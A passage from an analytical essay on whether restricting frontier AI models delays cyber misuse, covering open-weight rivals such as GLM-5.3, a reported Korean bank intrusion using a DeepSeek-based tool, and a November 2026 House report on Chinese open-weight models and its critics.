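The value of the second effect depends on how much open-weight developers rely on copying, which is disputed. The case of Mythos Preview suggests that restricting a model does not delay rivals for very long. Zhipu published a model with comparable hacking ability within about five months, although it may have learned from other American models that were on public sale.

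The head start that closed models have over open-weight ones does not matter for most fraud. Open-weight models have been able to write dozens of convincing bank emails for years, so a fraudster whom a provider refuses can use one of those instead. The head start matters for new abilities, and it ends gradually because the largest open-weight models need expensive computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models of up to a year earlier. A criminal without much money may therefore have to wait some months longer, or rent a computer from a company that could notice the misuse.

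### Was the head start worth having?

Some commentators doubt that it was. In June 2026, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that such abilities could no longer be confined to well-meaning users. That seems right as a forecast, but AISI's measurements still showed a gap in July, and the Glasswing figure suggests that defenders can do a lot in a few months.

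In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits a bolder claim from a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been available for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert had expected more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in danger.

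A run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called Black October. Lambert largely stood by the claim, but admitted being nervous about it and doubting that "fine" was the right word. Lambert also made the fair point that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To exploit a Firefox flaw, for instance, the attacker also has to get people to visit a particular website.

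The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are poor evidence of how much damage Mythos Preview would have done in April. By September, defenders had spent five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. If they had fixed the worst ones, a model like GLM-5.3 would do less damage than Mythos would have, and the calm would be partly a result of the head start that Lambert considers unnecessary. The comparison can't be tested directly, and even a good guess would require better data on how many of those flaws had been fixed.

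In a less reassuring case that the House committees raise, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker used a downloaded copy of the model, no provider could have seen the attack coming.

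### The House report and its critics

The committees' two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released their report on 20 November 2026. According to the official announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they examined where Chinese open-weight models come from, how companies acquire them, and whether American companies have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. They concluded that no American open-weight model offered what the market wanted at the price.

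The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei, which small American phone companies kept buying after Congress's first warnings because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, since anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. The study of vanished licences on GitHub also suggests that a model's origin can quickly become hard to trace. Replacing a model looks easier than replacing phone masts. DoorDash's six-month estimate was for one model that it had embedded in a larger system.

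*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's twelve recommendations. The government would support American open-weight models and systematically evaluate Chinese ones. Companies would have to keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Chinese models would be barred from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

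Most of the objections date from July, when a general ban was under discussion. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American start-ups warned President Trump that a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic. The signatories of the open-weights statement feared that premature restrictions would weaken competition and, according to *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026), could push more users towards Chinese systems. They also argued that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability. By September, Mozilla had reported that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

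These objections are weaker against the chairmen's narrower proposals. A start-up could keep using Qwen unless it wanted government contracts or sensitive infrastructure work, and the chairmen want more American open-weight models. The point about competition still applies, because a small company that has to drop its free model before bidding for a federal contract may well have to pay one of the large closed providers instead.

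Restrictions on buyers can limit dependence on China, the chairmen's main concern. They do much less to prevent misuse. The companies that would obey them, such as Airbnb, already monitor what their own users do with the model, and federal procurement rules would not have stopped whoever broke into the Korean banks.
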